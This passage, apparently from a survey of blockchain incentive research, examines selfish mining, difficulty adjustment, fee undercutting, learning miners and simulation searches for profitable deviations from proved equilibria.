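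Bitcoin resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, about two weeks, so that blocks arrive every ten minutes on average. The new difficulty depends only on how long the last 2,016 blocks in the chain took. Stale blocks don't count, so when selfish mining wastes blocks, the difficulty falls just as it would if computing power had dropped. After that, the selfish miner's income per hour rises in line with its share of the chain, and Eyal and Sirer's threshold applies again unchanged.

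Take again the pool with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, starting its attack just after a reset. These are its expected results by Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formulas:

| Measure | Honest mining | Selfish mining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of blocks in the chain | 30.0% | 32.7% |
| Blocks per day before the first adjustment | 43.2 | 37.1 |
| Blocks per day after it | 43.2 | 47.1 |
| Total blocks after 30 days | 1,296 | 1,235 |
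| Total blocks after 60 days | 2,592 | 2,647 |

The rows differ because this pool loses by deviating until the first difficulty adjustment and gains afterwards. That adjustment comes after 17.8 days instead of 14, when the pool is 108 blocks behind. The pool then gains 54 blocks every two weeks and breaks even on about day 46. Smaller pools have to wait longer. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco calculate ten weeks for a pool with 10% of the power and γ = 0.9, and nearly two years for a pool with 1% and γ = 0.99.

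The calculation assumes that every miner's computing power stays constant. An easier puzzle should attract new miners, who would take some of the benefit. The pool also needs enough money to get through the weeks of reduced income. A block reward was worth over $300,000 in early 2025, according to *Selfish mining under general stochastic rewards* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2025), so a pool that falls 108 blocks behind is missing more than $32 million in income. *On the profitability of selfish blockchain mining under consideration of ruin* (2020) adds electricity bills and the risk of bankruptcy to the model. In one case, the miner is selfish until the first adjustment and honest for the next period. Even without the risk of bankruptcy, it makes a profit only if electricity is cheap enough.

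If the difficulty rule is the cause, repairing the rule should remove the profit. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco propose counting the number $n'$ of stale blocks as well:

$$D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{old}} \cdot \frac{(2016+n') \times 10 \text{ minutes}}{\text{time taken by the 2016 blocks}}$$

Selfish mining increases the total $2016+n'$ and the time taken in the same proportion, so the difficulty does not change. But the repair depends on honest miners seeing and reporting the stale blocks. A simulator with realistic delays would help show how many they would miss.

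### An argument about the word "profitable"

Negy, Rizun and Sirer (2020), in *Selfish Mining Re-Examined*, simulated intermittent selfish mining, in which a miner mines selfishly for one difficulty period and honestly for the next. This strategy can earn more than honest mining even though the miner stops attacking as soon as the difficulty falls. In their most conservative scenario, it is profitable for a miner with more than 37% of the mining power. They also disputed the earlier calculation of how long selfish mining takes to become profitable.

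Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2020) answered with exact formulas in *Profit lag and alternate network mining*. Their threshold for the intermittent strategy at γ = 0 is 36.5%, close to the simulated 37%. For a pool with 10% of the power, the first difficulty period lasts 15.29 days in the simulation and 15.2872 days by the formula. The two groups' numbers agree, so more simulation couldn't have settled the dispute.

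They disagreed about when to measure profit. With 10% of the power and γ = 0.9, the intermittent miner is ahead of an honest one after its first two periods. The next selfish phase puts it behind again, and it moves ahead for good only after about thirteen adjustments, or more than six months, compared with five adjustments for plain selfish mining. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco also proved that whenever the intermittent strategy beats honest mining, plain selfish mining beats both. For the 30% pool in the table, the intermittent strategy averages 43.9 blocks a day in the long run, against 43.2 for honest mining and 47.1 for constant selfish mining. Negy and colleagues' result is still useful because it shows that an attacker can lower the difficulty first and then benefit while mining honestly.

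This delayed benefit also makes an attack's profit harder to measure. Monero calculates its difficulty from a sliding window of recent blocks, so an attack that looks like a loss while it lasts can turn out profitable soon afterwards. To allow for this, Lee and Kim paired each period in which Qubic appeared to be mining selfishly with the gap that followed, and counted Qubic's gains and losses over both.

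Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's 2020 paper also describes a deviation in which the miner hides no blocks. The miner leaves Bitcoin for one difficulty period and mines another coin that uses the same puzzle, such as Bitcoin Cash. Bitcoin's difficulty falls as a result, and the miner returns for the next period to mine at the lower difficulty. If both coins pay equally well to begin with, this beats honest mining for a miner of any size. A 30% miner would earn 14% more than by mining honestly, compared with 9% more from selfish mining at γ = 0.5. It's hard to see how a simulation of Bitcoin alone could have found this, because its agents would have had no other coin to mine.

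### Uneven rewards

So far, every block has been worth the same. On 22 August 2024, a protocol called Babylon began letting people lock up bitcoins, up to a total of 1,000, and users competed to get in by offering higher transaction fees. Bahrani and colleagues report that fees jumped from 0.138 bitcoins in one block to 9.515 in the next. Over seven blocks, fees averaged 9.64 bitcoins per block, about three times the fixed reward of 3.125.

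With rewards like these, a miner's share of the blocks no longer measures its income. Bahrani and colleagues therefore use expected reward per unit of time and model the difficulty adjustment explicitly. Their miner's income has three parts: the fixed reward, fees that build up steadily until someone finds a block, and an occasional random bonus. The miner hides a new block only if it is worth less than some cutoff, because hiding a more valuable block would risk too much.

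A miner who optimises for block rewards and fees together can profit from hiding blocks with about 22% less mining power than one who optimises for block rewards alone. A threshold of one third, for example, would fall to roughly 26%. A miner who goes after the random bonuses can profit with less than 10% of the mining power. Miners who earn both block rewards and fees also hide blocks less often than they would if they earned only fees.

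Bahrani and colleagues relaxed the assumption of equal rewards by extending the Markov chain. The 22% comes from a proof, and their simulation confirmed the algebra. Two special cases also reproduced older results for block rewards alone and for fees alone. The simulation can't show how often real fees jump as they did for Babylon. Blocks in their model still arrive instantly, so the model doesn't show whether delay and uneven rewards together would lower the threshold further.

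Outside income can far exceed a slashing penalty too. Bahrani and colleagues report that in April 2023 an attacker exploited a bug in the auction software that most Ethereum validators use, signed two conflicting blocks and took $20 million. The protocol slashed the attacker's stake by one ether, worth about $2,600 at the prices they quote. Developers have since fixed the bug. An equilibrium proof based only on protocol rewards would not have included the $20 million payoff.

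### What newer simulators test

The iblock simulator of Scatena and colleagues (December 2025) has much of what kjj asked for. Every node keeps its own copy of the chain, and blocks reach different nodes after different random delays. Of the seven simulators they compare, only iblock adjusts the difficulty.

Scatena and colleagues' selfish-mining experiment made little use of this. The runs covered two simulated days, or about 288 blocks, and so ended long before the first difficulty adjustment, at 2,016 blocks, which is what makes selfish mining profitable. They measured the pool's share of all rewards, as Eyal and Sirer had, and found the attack profitable at 40% of the mining power. But the attacker probably earned fewer coins than it would have by mining honestly. By the formula for γ = 0, a selfish pool of that size would get about 98 blocks into the chain in two days, and an honest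 one about 115.

Of these three assumptions, the experiment relaxed only the one about delay. Its agreement with the γ = 0 threshold suggests that one selfish node with random delays rarely wins a tie, which fits Göbel and colleagues' spatial model. But Scatena and colleagues didn't vary the delay or report γ, so the experiment mostly reproduces the old result in better software. Running it for two or three simulated months and counting the coins earned would test something new.

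*Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios* (2026) simulates several selfish pools instead of a single attacker, but still takes γ as an input.

### A new proof to test

All these studies start from honest mining as Bitcoin defines it and look for strategies that beat it. Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026), in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, instead changed the definition of honest behaviour. Under their rule, called inertial mining, a miner stays on its current branch unless a competing branch is at least $I$ blocks longer. If nobody deviates, there is only one branch and miners behave exactly as they do now. They prove that this rule is an equilibrium if every miner has less than half the mining power and $I$ is large enough.

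The rule defeats selfish mining because miners no longer switch to a chain that is only one block ahead. From a level start, a miner with 30% of the power has a 1.4% chance of ever getting five blocks ahead of the rest. With 45% the chance is 37%, so $I$ has to grow as the largest miner's share approaches one half.

Ruling out every other deviation is harder, and the proof does it by bookkeeping. Suppose the miners find $N$ blocks in total, with $N$ large. The deviating miner gets $L$ blocks into the chain and pushes out $K$ of the roughly $(1-\alpha)N$ blocks that the others find. Its share of the chain is at most α exactly when its gains stay within a budget:

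$$\frac{L}{L+(1-\alpha)N-K} \le \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (1-\alpha)L+\alpha K \le \alpha(1-\alpha)N$$

An honest miner has $L = \alpha N$ and $K = 0$, which uses exactly the whole budget. Mueller-Frank and colleagues assign every displaced block to one of the deviator's blocks, then show that none of the deviator's blocks exceeds its share of the budget in expectation by more than a negligible amount. A block mined to displace others may itself be lost, and when $I$ is large, that risk outweighs the gain.

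The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Miners find exactly one block per period, and everybody sees a published block before the next period starts.
- Each miner's share of the power is fixed, and all but one of the miners follow the rule.
- A miner cares only about its long-run share of the blocks, and every block counts the same.
- $I$ is "sufficiently large". Mueller-Frank and colleagues haven't calculated how large, though they conjecture that a practical value will do unless somebody is very close to half.

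The game has other equilibria. In one, every miner works only on its own chain and the largest miner ends up with all the blocks, though the researchers don't consider this equilibrium realistic.

The first thing to put back is delay, which can cause accidental splits in the chain. Göbel and colleagues' simulated network split more than twice a day with nobody attacking it. Under Bitcoin's present rule, the next block usually ends the split. Under inertial mining, miners on each side would stay on their own branch until one branch led by $I$ blocks. If mining power were evenly divided, this would take $I^2$ blocks on average, which is about four hours for $I = 5$ and seventeen hours for $I = 10$. At $I = 10$, the next accidental split would often start before the last one ended. Mueller-Frank and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest choosing at random between branches when a fork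 is only one block long. They believe that their proof also covers this version and that the rule can withstand network outages, but they haven't proved either. A simulator with realistic delays could measure how long splits last for each value of $I$. It could also include an attacker who releases hidden blocks to keep two honest branches level. This attack is pointless in the theorem's model because all the honest miners there are on the same branch.

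Adding uneven rewards would test the assumption that every block counts the same. The rule may well hold up, because a large $I$ makes it hard to replace any particular block. But a block with unusually high fees could justify a gamble that the budget above rules out for ordinary blocks.

Measuring profit per unit of time raises a problem that no value of $I$ can solve. A miner who leaves for another coin and returns when the difficulty has dropped publishes every block immediately and never starts a fork. The miner's long-run share of Bitcoin's blocks falls, so the move is a loss under the theorem, but Grunspan and Pérez-Marco calculate that the miner's income rises.

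## Do agents who learn reach the equilibrium that was proved?

In most of the attacks discussed so far, one miner or pool changes strategy while the rest stay honest. If all miners can adapt, a proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't show how they would reach it. A simulation can investigate this by letting agents try strategies, see what they earn and adjust. Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues (2016), in *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward*, did this for a future Bitcoin in which the fixed reward has run out and miners earn only transaction fees. They proved that an equilibrium exists, then simulated a population of learning miners. Whether the miners reached it depended on which strategies they could choose from, and probably also on how large they were.

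### Undercutting

Fees accumulate while miners search for a block, and whoever finds it can take them all. Suppose the latest block collected 100 coins in fees and another 5 have arrived since. A miner who extends the chain can collect 5. The miner could instead do what Carlsten and colleagues call undercutting, which is to build a rival to the latest block on the block before it and choose from all 105 coins. If the miner takes 55 and leaves 50, the next miner has a good reason to build on the rival block, because the original branch offers only 5.

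It works only if the next miner responds to the bait. Honest miners keep to the tied block that reached them first, so if everybody is honest, the rival block earns nothing. The simulated miners therefore choose among strategies that differ in how they respond to a tie and how much they leave behind:

- **DefaultCompliant** is ordinary honest mining, and takes all the fees available.
- **PettyCompliant** does the same, except that in a tie it builds on the block that leaves the most fees unclaimed.
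- **LazyFork** compares the fees still waiting with the fees in the latest block. If the latest block holds more, it undercuts. Either way it takes half of what is available, so in the example it would take 52.5 coins and leave 52.5.
- **Function-Fork(f)** takes $f(x)$ when $x$ is available, for some chosen function $f$. It works out what it would get by extending the chain and by undercutting, and does whichever pays more. An undercutter can take no more than the block it replaces, since otherwise its own block would be the less attractive one.

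PettyCompliant does little harm by itself and costs a miner nothing. In simulations with enough network delay to cause accidental forks, it beat DefaultCompliant whatever the other miners were doing. But once some miners are PettyCompliant, miners using more aggressive strategies can bribe them.

### How the simulated miners learn

Each round of the simulator lasts 1/600 of the average block interval, or one second in Bitcoin. In each round, every miner decides which block to extend and how many fees to include, a random draw determines whether it finds a block, and it then decides what to publish. Fees arrive at a constant rate, every block has room for all of them, and in the reported runs miners learn of published blocks instantly. Fees are measured in units of the amount that arrives during one average block interval, so an average block is worth 1.

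A game is a long run of rounds, typically enough for 10,000 blocks, during which each miner sticks to one strategy. Miners learn between games, using an algorithm called EXP3. Each miner keeps a weight $w_k$ for each of the $n$ strategies on its menu and picks strategy $k$ with probability

$$p_k = (1-\varepsilon)\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

If strategy $k$ then earns a payoff $r$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the miner multiplies $w_k$ by $e^{\varepsilon r/(n p_k)}$. The miner never finds out what the other strategies would have earned in that game. Dividing by $p_k$ makes up for this, because a strategy that the miner rarely tries gets a bigger adjustment each time. The second term in the formula makes sure that it tries every strategy occasionally. (This ε is a learning rate, not the ε of an ε-equilibrium.)

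EXP3 comes with a guarantee. Over $T$ games, a miner's expected total payoff falls short of the best single strategy's total by at most

$$2\varepsilon T + \frac{n\ln n}{\varepsilon}$$

With nine strategies, ε = 0.01 and 300,000 games, the shortfall is at most 0.027 per game. The importance of this shortfall depends on the payoff scale. If a payoff of 1 means all the fees in a game, an average miner among 200 earns only 0.005, which is less than the possible shortfall, so the guarantee is useless. If 1 means twice an average miner's income, the shortfall is at most about 5% of what an average miner earns.

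### What "no regret" guarantees

Suppose the shortfall per game shrinks towards zero for every miner, which requires a smaller ε in longer runs. Write down which strategies all the miners used in each game, and let σ be the frequencies of these combinations. Then for every miner $i$ and every strategy $k$ on its menu,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}\left[u_i(s)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}\left[u_i(k, s_{-i})\right]$$

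The left side is what the miner earned on average. The right side is what it would have earned on average by playing $k$ in every game against what the others actually did. This inequality is both the no-regret condition and the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, so no-regret learners always end up at one.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a much weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose two players always make the same move, playing rock, paper and scissors in a third of the games each, so that every game is a draw. A player who had always played rock instead would have won a third of the games, lost a third and drawn a third, which is no better on average. The same is true of paper and scissors, so neither player has any regret, and this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet in every game, either player could have won by switching to the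 move that beats the other's.

Miners could in principle cycle through undercutting strategies in the same way, with no regret and no stable behaviour. Carlsten and colleagues acknowledge that learning need not settle down. The condition also compares a miner's income only with what it would have earned from the strategies it was allowed to choose.

### More bait, or less

In one set of runs, the miners chose among nine versions of Function-Fork with $f(x) = kx$, so each version took a fixed fraction $k$ of the available fees. The program treated each of the 200 miners as negligibly small, ignoring the possibility that one miner would find two blocks in a row. A strategy that took slightly less than the most common one did best, so it spread, and then a strategy that took slightly less again did better. This continued until the smallest of the nine fractions dominated.

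Suppose fees worth 2 are waiting and every other miner takes half. A miner who also takes half gets a block worth 1 and leaves 1 behind. The next miner could get 1 by undercutting but only 0.5 by continuing. Continuing becomes as good only once another 1 in fees has arrived, which takes one block interval. The block can be undercut until then, so it survives with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%, and earns 0.37 on average. A miner who takes only a third gets 0.67 and leaves 1.33. The next miner can then get 0.67 either way, so the block is safe from the start.

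Carlsten and colleagues describe this as a situation without an equilibrium, in which undercutting grows ever more aggressive. The simulation did settle, but only because the miners had reached the smallest of the nine fractions available to them. They would presumably have moved to a smaller one if they could.

When the simulation instead used eight miners who each held a significant share of the mining power, strategies that left less bait stayed dominant. A miner with an eighth of the power finds the next block itself one time in eight. It then extends its own chain, so its earlier block survives however little bait it left. This reduces the benefit of leaving more. The theorem covers only a crowd of miners with negligible power, but the eight-miner case is closer to Bitcoin, where a few pools control most of the power.

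### The proved equilibrium

The linear strategies never settle, so Carlsten and colleagues looked for a function $f$ that is a best response to itself. Their Theorem 5.1 gives a family of them. For any constant $b$ up to about 0.2, let

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \le b \\ -W_0\left(-b\,e^{x-2b}\right) & b < x < 2b-\ln b-1 \\ 1 & x \ge 2b-\ln b-1 \end{cases}$$

Here $W_0$ is the Lambert W function, the inverse of $ze^z$, and the strategy is nicknamed "Lambert" after it. With $b = 0.1$, a miner takes everything if 0.1 or less is waiting, 0.30 if 1 is waiting, and 1 if 1.5 or more is waiting.

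To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose $x$ is waiting and a miner claims an amount $B$ between $b$ and 1. The others use $f$, so they will try to undercut the block until a further $f^{-1}(B) + B - x$ in fees has arrived. Fees arrive at a rate of one per block interval, so the chance that nobody finds a block before then is $e^{-(f^{-1}(B)+B-x)}$. For this particular $f$, the inverse is $f^{-1}(B) = 2b + \ln(B/b) - B$, and the expected payoff is

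$$B\,e^{-(f^{-1}(B)+B-x)} = B\,e^{x-2b}\cdot\frac{b}{B} = b\,e^{x-2b}$$

A miner who doubles its claim $B$ halves its chance of keeping it, so $B$ cancels out of the miner's expected earnings. With $b = 0.1$ and $x = 1$, the miner earns 0.22 on average whether it claims 0.22, which it is certain to keep, or 0.9, which it might lose.

The theorem has two conditions:

- Every miner is negligibly small.
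- Miners may build only on the latest block or the one before it. Nobody goes back two blocks, however rich the older block is.

The equilibrium is bad for users because their transactions wait in a growing backlog. A block takes at most 1 in fees and fees arrive at 1 per interval, so the backlog behaves like a random walk with no tendency to shrink. Its expected size after $n$ block intervals is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. After a year, or about 52,600 intervals, the backlog is roughly 230 blocks' worth of fees, which means a day and a half of waiting. A large enough backlog does remove the incentive to undercut. With $b = 0.1$, once 2.5 blocks' worth of fees are waiting, a miner can take 1 and still leave enough for the next miner to take 1 as well.

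When both options pay a miner the same, the paper's definition of Function-Fork has the miner undercut, but its proof has the miner continue. With a large backlog, both options pay exactly 1 nearly all the time, so simulated miners that followed the definition literally would keep forking where the theorem predicts no forking.

The proof also doesn't show whether miners would adopt the strategy. When all the other miners play Lambert, a miner loses no income by making a different claim, so it has no financial reason to switch to $f$. Carlsten and colleagues consider it intractable to prove that miners who learn would adopt $f$, even if 99% of miners already had. They instead simulated learning among 100 negligible miners, who could also choose several other strategies. Lambert began with a weight of 0.0001 and became the strongest strategy, so it must have earned more than the others while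 they were still common.

Neither the simulation nor the proof could have produced this result alone. A search over linear strategies would not have found the Lambert function, and the proof shows only that no agent gains by switching strategies once all agents play the equilibrium. Although no strategy can beat the Lambert strategy at equilibrium, one that was not programmed into the simulation might still beat it before the agents get there.

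### How many honest miners would stop it?

Honest mining is also an equilibrium of the fee-only game, at least for miners with negligible hash power on a network without delay, because an undercutter's block always loses if everyone else is DefaultCompliant. Carlsten and colleagues therefore asked how many miners would have to stay DefaultCompliant, out of conviction or inertia, to make undercutting unprofitable.

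Suppose a fraction $y$ of mining power is DefaultCompliant, the rest is PettyCompliant, and one small miner switches to Function-Fork with $f(x) = x$. Let $G$ be the fees in the latest block and $A$ the fees waiting when the miner finds its own block. Each is the fees from one random block interval, so both are exponentially distributed with mean 1. A miner who always extends the chain earns $A$, which averages 1. The forker also earns $A$ when $A > G$. When $G > A$, it undercuts and earns $G$ if a PettyCompliant miner finds the next block, which happens with probability $1-y$.

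The larger of two such amounts averages 3/2, and each of them is the larger half the time, so each case contributes 3/4. Forking is at least as good as honest mining if

$$\frac34 + (1-y)\cdot\frac34 \ge 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y \le \frac23$$

The simulation results matched the algebra and also covered the values of $y$ that couldn't be solved algebraically. With 100 miners, a fixed share of them DefaultCompliant and the others learning, the mix of strategies settled after about 300,000 games. The learning miners still used forking strategies even when up to 66% of all miners refused to deviate.

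It would be a mistake to read two-thirds as a safe level of honesty, because the figure belongs to one rather crude strategy. This forker undercuts whenever the latest block is richer than the waiting fees, even if the attempt will probably fail. A more selective one would undercut only while $(1-y)G > A$, and give up once enough new fees had arrived. Writing $q = 1-y$, its average income is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(A,\,qG)\right] = 1 + \frac{q^2}{1+q}$$

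This is above 1 for every $q > 0$. At the supposed threshold, where two-thirds of miners are DefaultCompliant, the selective forker earns 8.3% more than an honest miner. When 90% are DefaultCompliant, it earns 0.9% more, which might not be worth the trouble. So this model has no threshold, and the gain shrinks gradually as more miners are honest. A simulation can't show this if its menu leaves out the selective strategy.

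The same caution applies to proposed remedies. Budinský, Homoliak and Stančíková (2023), in *Fee-Redistribution Smart Contracts for Transaction-Fee-Based Regime of Blockchains*, propose paying part of each block's fees into a shared fund, from which every miner draws roughly the recent average. They modified Carlsten and colleagues' simulator, repeated the experiment, and found that the required share of DefaultCompliant miners fell from 66% to 30%. The calculation above gives a similar answer. If 60% of fees go into the fund, as in their worked example, the crude forker breaks even at $y = 1/3$.

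Above that level, a selective forker would still profit, but much less. With half of the miners DefaultCompliant, its gain falls from 17% without the fund to about 1.5% with it. The remedy is worth having, though the drop from 66% to 30% is a poor measure of its benefit.

### Full blocks, uneven fees and pools

Carlsten and colleagues unrealistically assume, in both their proof and their simulation, that every block has room for every transaction and that fees arrive steadily. They chose steady arrival to show that the trouble comes from fees building up between blocks and not from erratic demand. On block space, they reported that 702 of the 1,000 most recent blocks in July 2016 were full, and that the fees in full blocks had a standard deviation of half their mean. They expected undercutting to survive in a weaker form. Their simulator can also represent a mining pool only as one large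 miner.

Later work suggests that a queue of unconfirmed transactions strongly affects whether miners agree on one chain. Kraner, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Agent-based Modelling of Bitcoin Consensus without Block Rewards*, simulated 100 miners on a network with delays and randomly arriving transactions, and capped each block at 100 transactions. Each miner had two fixed numbers: the share of waiting transactions it would put in its own block, and the largest share it would tolerate in another miner's block. When all miners had the same two numbers and transactions were plentiful, they agreed on one chain for almost any values, because a full block used up only a small part of the queue. When transactions were scarce, they agreed only for a narrow range of values. When each miner drew its numbers at random, no overall agreement emerged unless transactions were extremely plentiful.

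The model shows how much intolerance a chain can withstand, but not whether anybody would choose to be intolerant, because its miners have no incomes and never change their behaviour. Kraner and colleagues suggest payoff-based updating as future work.

Sarenche, Nikova and colleagues (2024), in *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards*, included incomes and used records of real waiting transactions. They trained a single attacker by reinforcement learning, with limited block space and fees that build up as they did in particular hours of 2023. Much like the selective forker above, their attacker decides how long to keep undercutting before giving up. With no block reward, an attacker with a third of the mining power profited from combining undercutting with selfish mining, even when all other miners kept to the older block in a tie. The profit grew with the share of PettyCompliant miners.

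The attack paid much better under conditions from one October morning than under those from a December night. At times in October, filling a block required including transactions that paid the minimum fee of 1 satoshi (a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) per unit of space. At that rate, a full block is guaranteed to earn only 0.01 bitcoins. In December the corresponding rate was 80 satoshis, which guaranteed at least 0.8 bitcoins. A miner who can count on earning that much by extending the chain has less reason to compete for the previous block. Sarenche and colleagues conclude that a higher fee level at the bottom of the queue protects the chain. This agrees with Kraner and colleagues' finding and with the stabilizing effect of the backlog in the Lambert equilibrium. But only one miner learns in their model, so it measures how much that miner gains by deviating and can't show where a population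 of learners would end up.

Pools are the least explored of the three omissions, and they matter partly because of electricity costs. Just after a block there are almost no fees to earn, so a rational miner switches its machines off until enough have accumulated. Carlsten and colleagues calculate that this "mining gap" can cut the network's effective power by as much as half, compared with the same machines under fixed rewards. They set electricity costs to zero in their simulations, so their miners could never learn to switch off. Tsabary and Eyal later simulated the gap and found that it favours larger coalitions, according to *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025). The gap could therefore push a population of small miners towards a few large ones, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

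Lee (2026), in *Bitcoin After Block Rewards*, looked for signs of deviation in about 100,000 real blocks on either side of the 2024 halving, when the block reward fell from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoins. Lee gave each block an audit score, which is its revenue divided by what the miner could have collected from the public queue. An undercutter leaves fees behind on purpose, so widespread undercutting should lower the scores. Lee found no lasting increase in low-scoring blocks. This is reassuring about the present, but the block reward after the halving was still much larger than typical fees. The audit score also can't detect PettyCompliant miners, who fill their blocks normally and differ only in how they break ties.

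Lee also calculates that in a fee-only Bitcoin, a miner would deviate for an extra gain of just 0.17% of the block's revenue. In the model, this is the risk of losing a block by publishing it about one second late. The percentage would be the same with a block reward, but without one the revenue is smaller, and so is the bribe or private fee that would tempt a miner. Each simulated miner compares its own two payoffs and ignores what others are doing, and Lee doesn't treat pools as strategic players. None of these studies has several large pools learning at the same time while blocks are full, although that is probably the case closest to Bitcoin's future.

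### Learning by imitation

Miners could also learn by copying whoever earns more. Zhang and Tian (2022), in *On Blockchain We Cooperate*, analyse this for a committee that votes on blocks, as in many proof-of-stake systems. Members are either honest or "Byzantine", the usual word for participants who try to break the protocol. If $x_t$ is the honest share in round $t$, and $V_H$ and $V_B$ are the expected payoffs of the two strategies, then

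$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t V_H(x_t)}{x_t V_H(x_t) + (1-x_t)V_B(x_t)}$$

If 60% of agents are honest and they earn 20% more than Byzantine agents, the honest share rises to 64% in the next round. The process can end with all agents honest, all Byzantine, or a stable mixture.

The starting share decides which. Suppose both groups are large enough to win a vote. Then honesty takes over if the initial honest share exceeds

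$$\frac{R-c+\kappa}{2R-2c+\kappa}$$

where $R$ is the reward for voting for an accepted block, $c$ the cost of sending a vote, and κ the loss to honest members when an invalid block gets through. With $R = 10$, $c = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the tipping point is 53%. A committee that starts at 55% becomes entirely honest, while one that starts at 50% becomes entirely Byzantine, under identical rules and payments. Both outcomes are equilibria, so an equilibrium proof for honest behaviour would be correct in both committees and no help in telling them apart.

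Zhang and Tian recommend higher rewards because they lower this tipping point. But if acceptance takes more than half of the committee, the honest and Byzantine groups can't both be large enough to win a vote. Under a two-thirds rule like Ethereum's, Zhang and Tian's conditions for which strategy wins don't depend on the payments. Honesty wins if at least two-thirds of the committee start out honest, and the Byzantine strategy wins if no more than one-third do. In between, neither group can pass anything and the committee is stuck.

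Imitators also cannot discover a strategy that nobody is using, whereas EXP3 miners can. If nobody is honest at the start, $x_t$ stays at zero because there is no honest agent to copy. An EXP3 miner still tries every strategy on its menu from time to time, which is how Lambert could grow from a weight of 0.0001. A simulation of imitators needs runs from many starting mixtures, because a run that begins with 90% honest agents may end with 100% only because it started so high.

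## How can a simulation search for a profitable deviation?

The most direct check on an equilibrium proof is to take the proved strategies as given and try to beat them. The procedure follows the definition of a Nash equilibrium:

1. Give every simulated agent the strategy that the proof prescribes, and estimate what one chosen agent earns.
2. Change that agent's strategy, leave everybody else's alone, and estimate its earnings again.
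3. Try as many other strategies as possible. The largest improvement is the estimated deviation gain.
4. Do the same for every kind of participant, since a strategy that pays a miner with 30% of the power may ruin one with 5%.

A deviation that clearly earns more in simulation refutes the equilibrium within the model, but a search that finds no such deviation only bounds the gain from the strategies it tested. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) uses separate symbols for regret within a restricted set of strategies and regret in the full game, because the first can be zero while the second is large.

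The search can skip strategies that randomise, because if a random mixture beats honesty, at least one of the strategies in the mixture does too. Mueller-Frank and colleagues use this to simplify their proof about inertial mining. The search does have to compare whole strategies. They warn that testing changes to a single move, which is enough in many repeated games, doesn't work for mining. A miner's long-run share of the blocks doesn't depend on any one move, so such a test would always find a gain of zero.

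### How many runs it takes

Suppose each run gives a payoff between 0 and 1 and the runs are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the average of $n$ runs misses the true mean by more than ε with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $K$ payoffs to estimate, the chance that at least one misses is at most $K$ times as large. Keeping that chance below δ requires

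$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs for each payoff. For honesty and 99 alternatives, $K = 100$. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the search needs about 41,500 runs of each, or 4.15 million in total. A deviation gain is the difference between two payoffs, so its estimate can be off by 2ε, or 0.02. An apparent gain of 0.015 therefore proves nothing, while a gain of 0.03 refutes the equilibrium at 95% confidence.

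The number of runs needed per strategy grows slowly as strategies are added. Estimating 10,000 payoffs instead of 100 raises it only from 41,500 to 64,500. Greater precision requires many more runs, because halving ε quadruples the number.

Payoffs on another scale must first be divided by their range, and slashing makes that range wide. In the audit game with a stake of 30, a worker who fakes a job ends up either 1 better off or 29 worse off than one who does it honestly. By this formula, distinguishing the average loss of 0.5 from zero takes about 6,600 jobs, while nearly 700 are enough to put the expected average two standard errors below zero. The formula gives a larger number because it holds for any distribution of payoffs.

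A careless search also tends to find gains that don't exist. If 99 alternatives are exactly as good as honesty, the luckiest will typically look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. The remedy is to rerun the apparent winner with new random seeds and believe only the second result.

The same error bound applies to a whole table of payoffs. If every entry is within ε of the truth, an exact equilibrium of the table is a 2ε-equilibrium of the simulated game, and the reverse also holds. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) studies guarantees of this kind. These guarantees relate the table only to the simulated game, so they don't cover strategies that nobody programmed into the simulator.

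### Censorship on Chainweb

A simulation can search for a profitable deviation by comparing as few as two strategies. In the Chainweb experiment by Chitra and colleagues, the two were honest mining and censorship, and honest miners' lead over censors shrank from about 7% to 1% as censors became more common.

Only the first of these numbers is relevant to whether honesty is an equilibrium, because that question concerns one censor among honest miners. A lone censor loses roughly 7% of its income, so an outsider who wanted a chain censored would have to pay the first miner at least that much. Later recruits would be cheaper. The simulation omits such payments, even though a miner would be unlikely to censor for the block rewards alone.

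Chitra and colleagues' text and plot caption conflict on whether censorship could sustain itself once most miners censor. According to the text, censors win when more than about half of miners censor. If so, universal censorship is also an equilibrium, and a large enough group of censors would have no reason to return to honest mining. According to the caption, honesty is dominant, which would mean that every censor would always do better to stop. Chainweb therefore has two stable outcomes if the text is right, but only one if the caption is.

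### The best strategy for one attacker

For a single selfish miner, Sapirshtein and colleagues searched every strategy at once. When all other miners are honest, the attacker's situation depends on the length of its own branch, the length of the public branch, and whether it can force a tie or has already done so. The attacker can give up its branch, publish enough to overtake the public branch, publish enough to tie, or wait.

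This is almost a Markov decision process, except that the attacker wants to maximise a ratio, its share of the blocks. Sapirshtein and colleagues handled this by guessing the best possible share, ρ. They gave the attacker a reward of $1-\rho$ for each of its own blocks in the chain and $-\rho$ for each block of the others, so a strategy with a share of exactly ρ has an average reward of zero. If the best strategy averages more than zero, the guess was too low, and if it averages less, the guess was too high. Repeatedly halving the interval of possible shares finds the right value.

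A computer can't handle branches of unlimited length, so they solved two versions that stop at, for example, 75 blocks. One forces the attacker to give up at that point, which underestimates its revenue. The other pays it more than it could have earned from there, which overestimates it. The true optimum lies between the two results. For most attackers these bounds are nearly equal, but with 47.5% of the power and γ = 0, the best strategy they found earns 80.2% of the blocks and the upper bound is 90.5%. The gap is wider here because such an attacker often has very long branches, which the cut-off affects.

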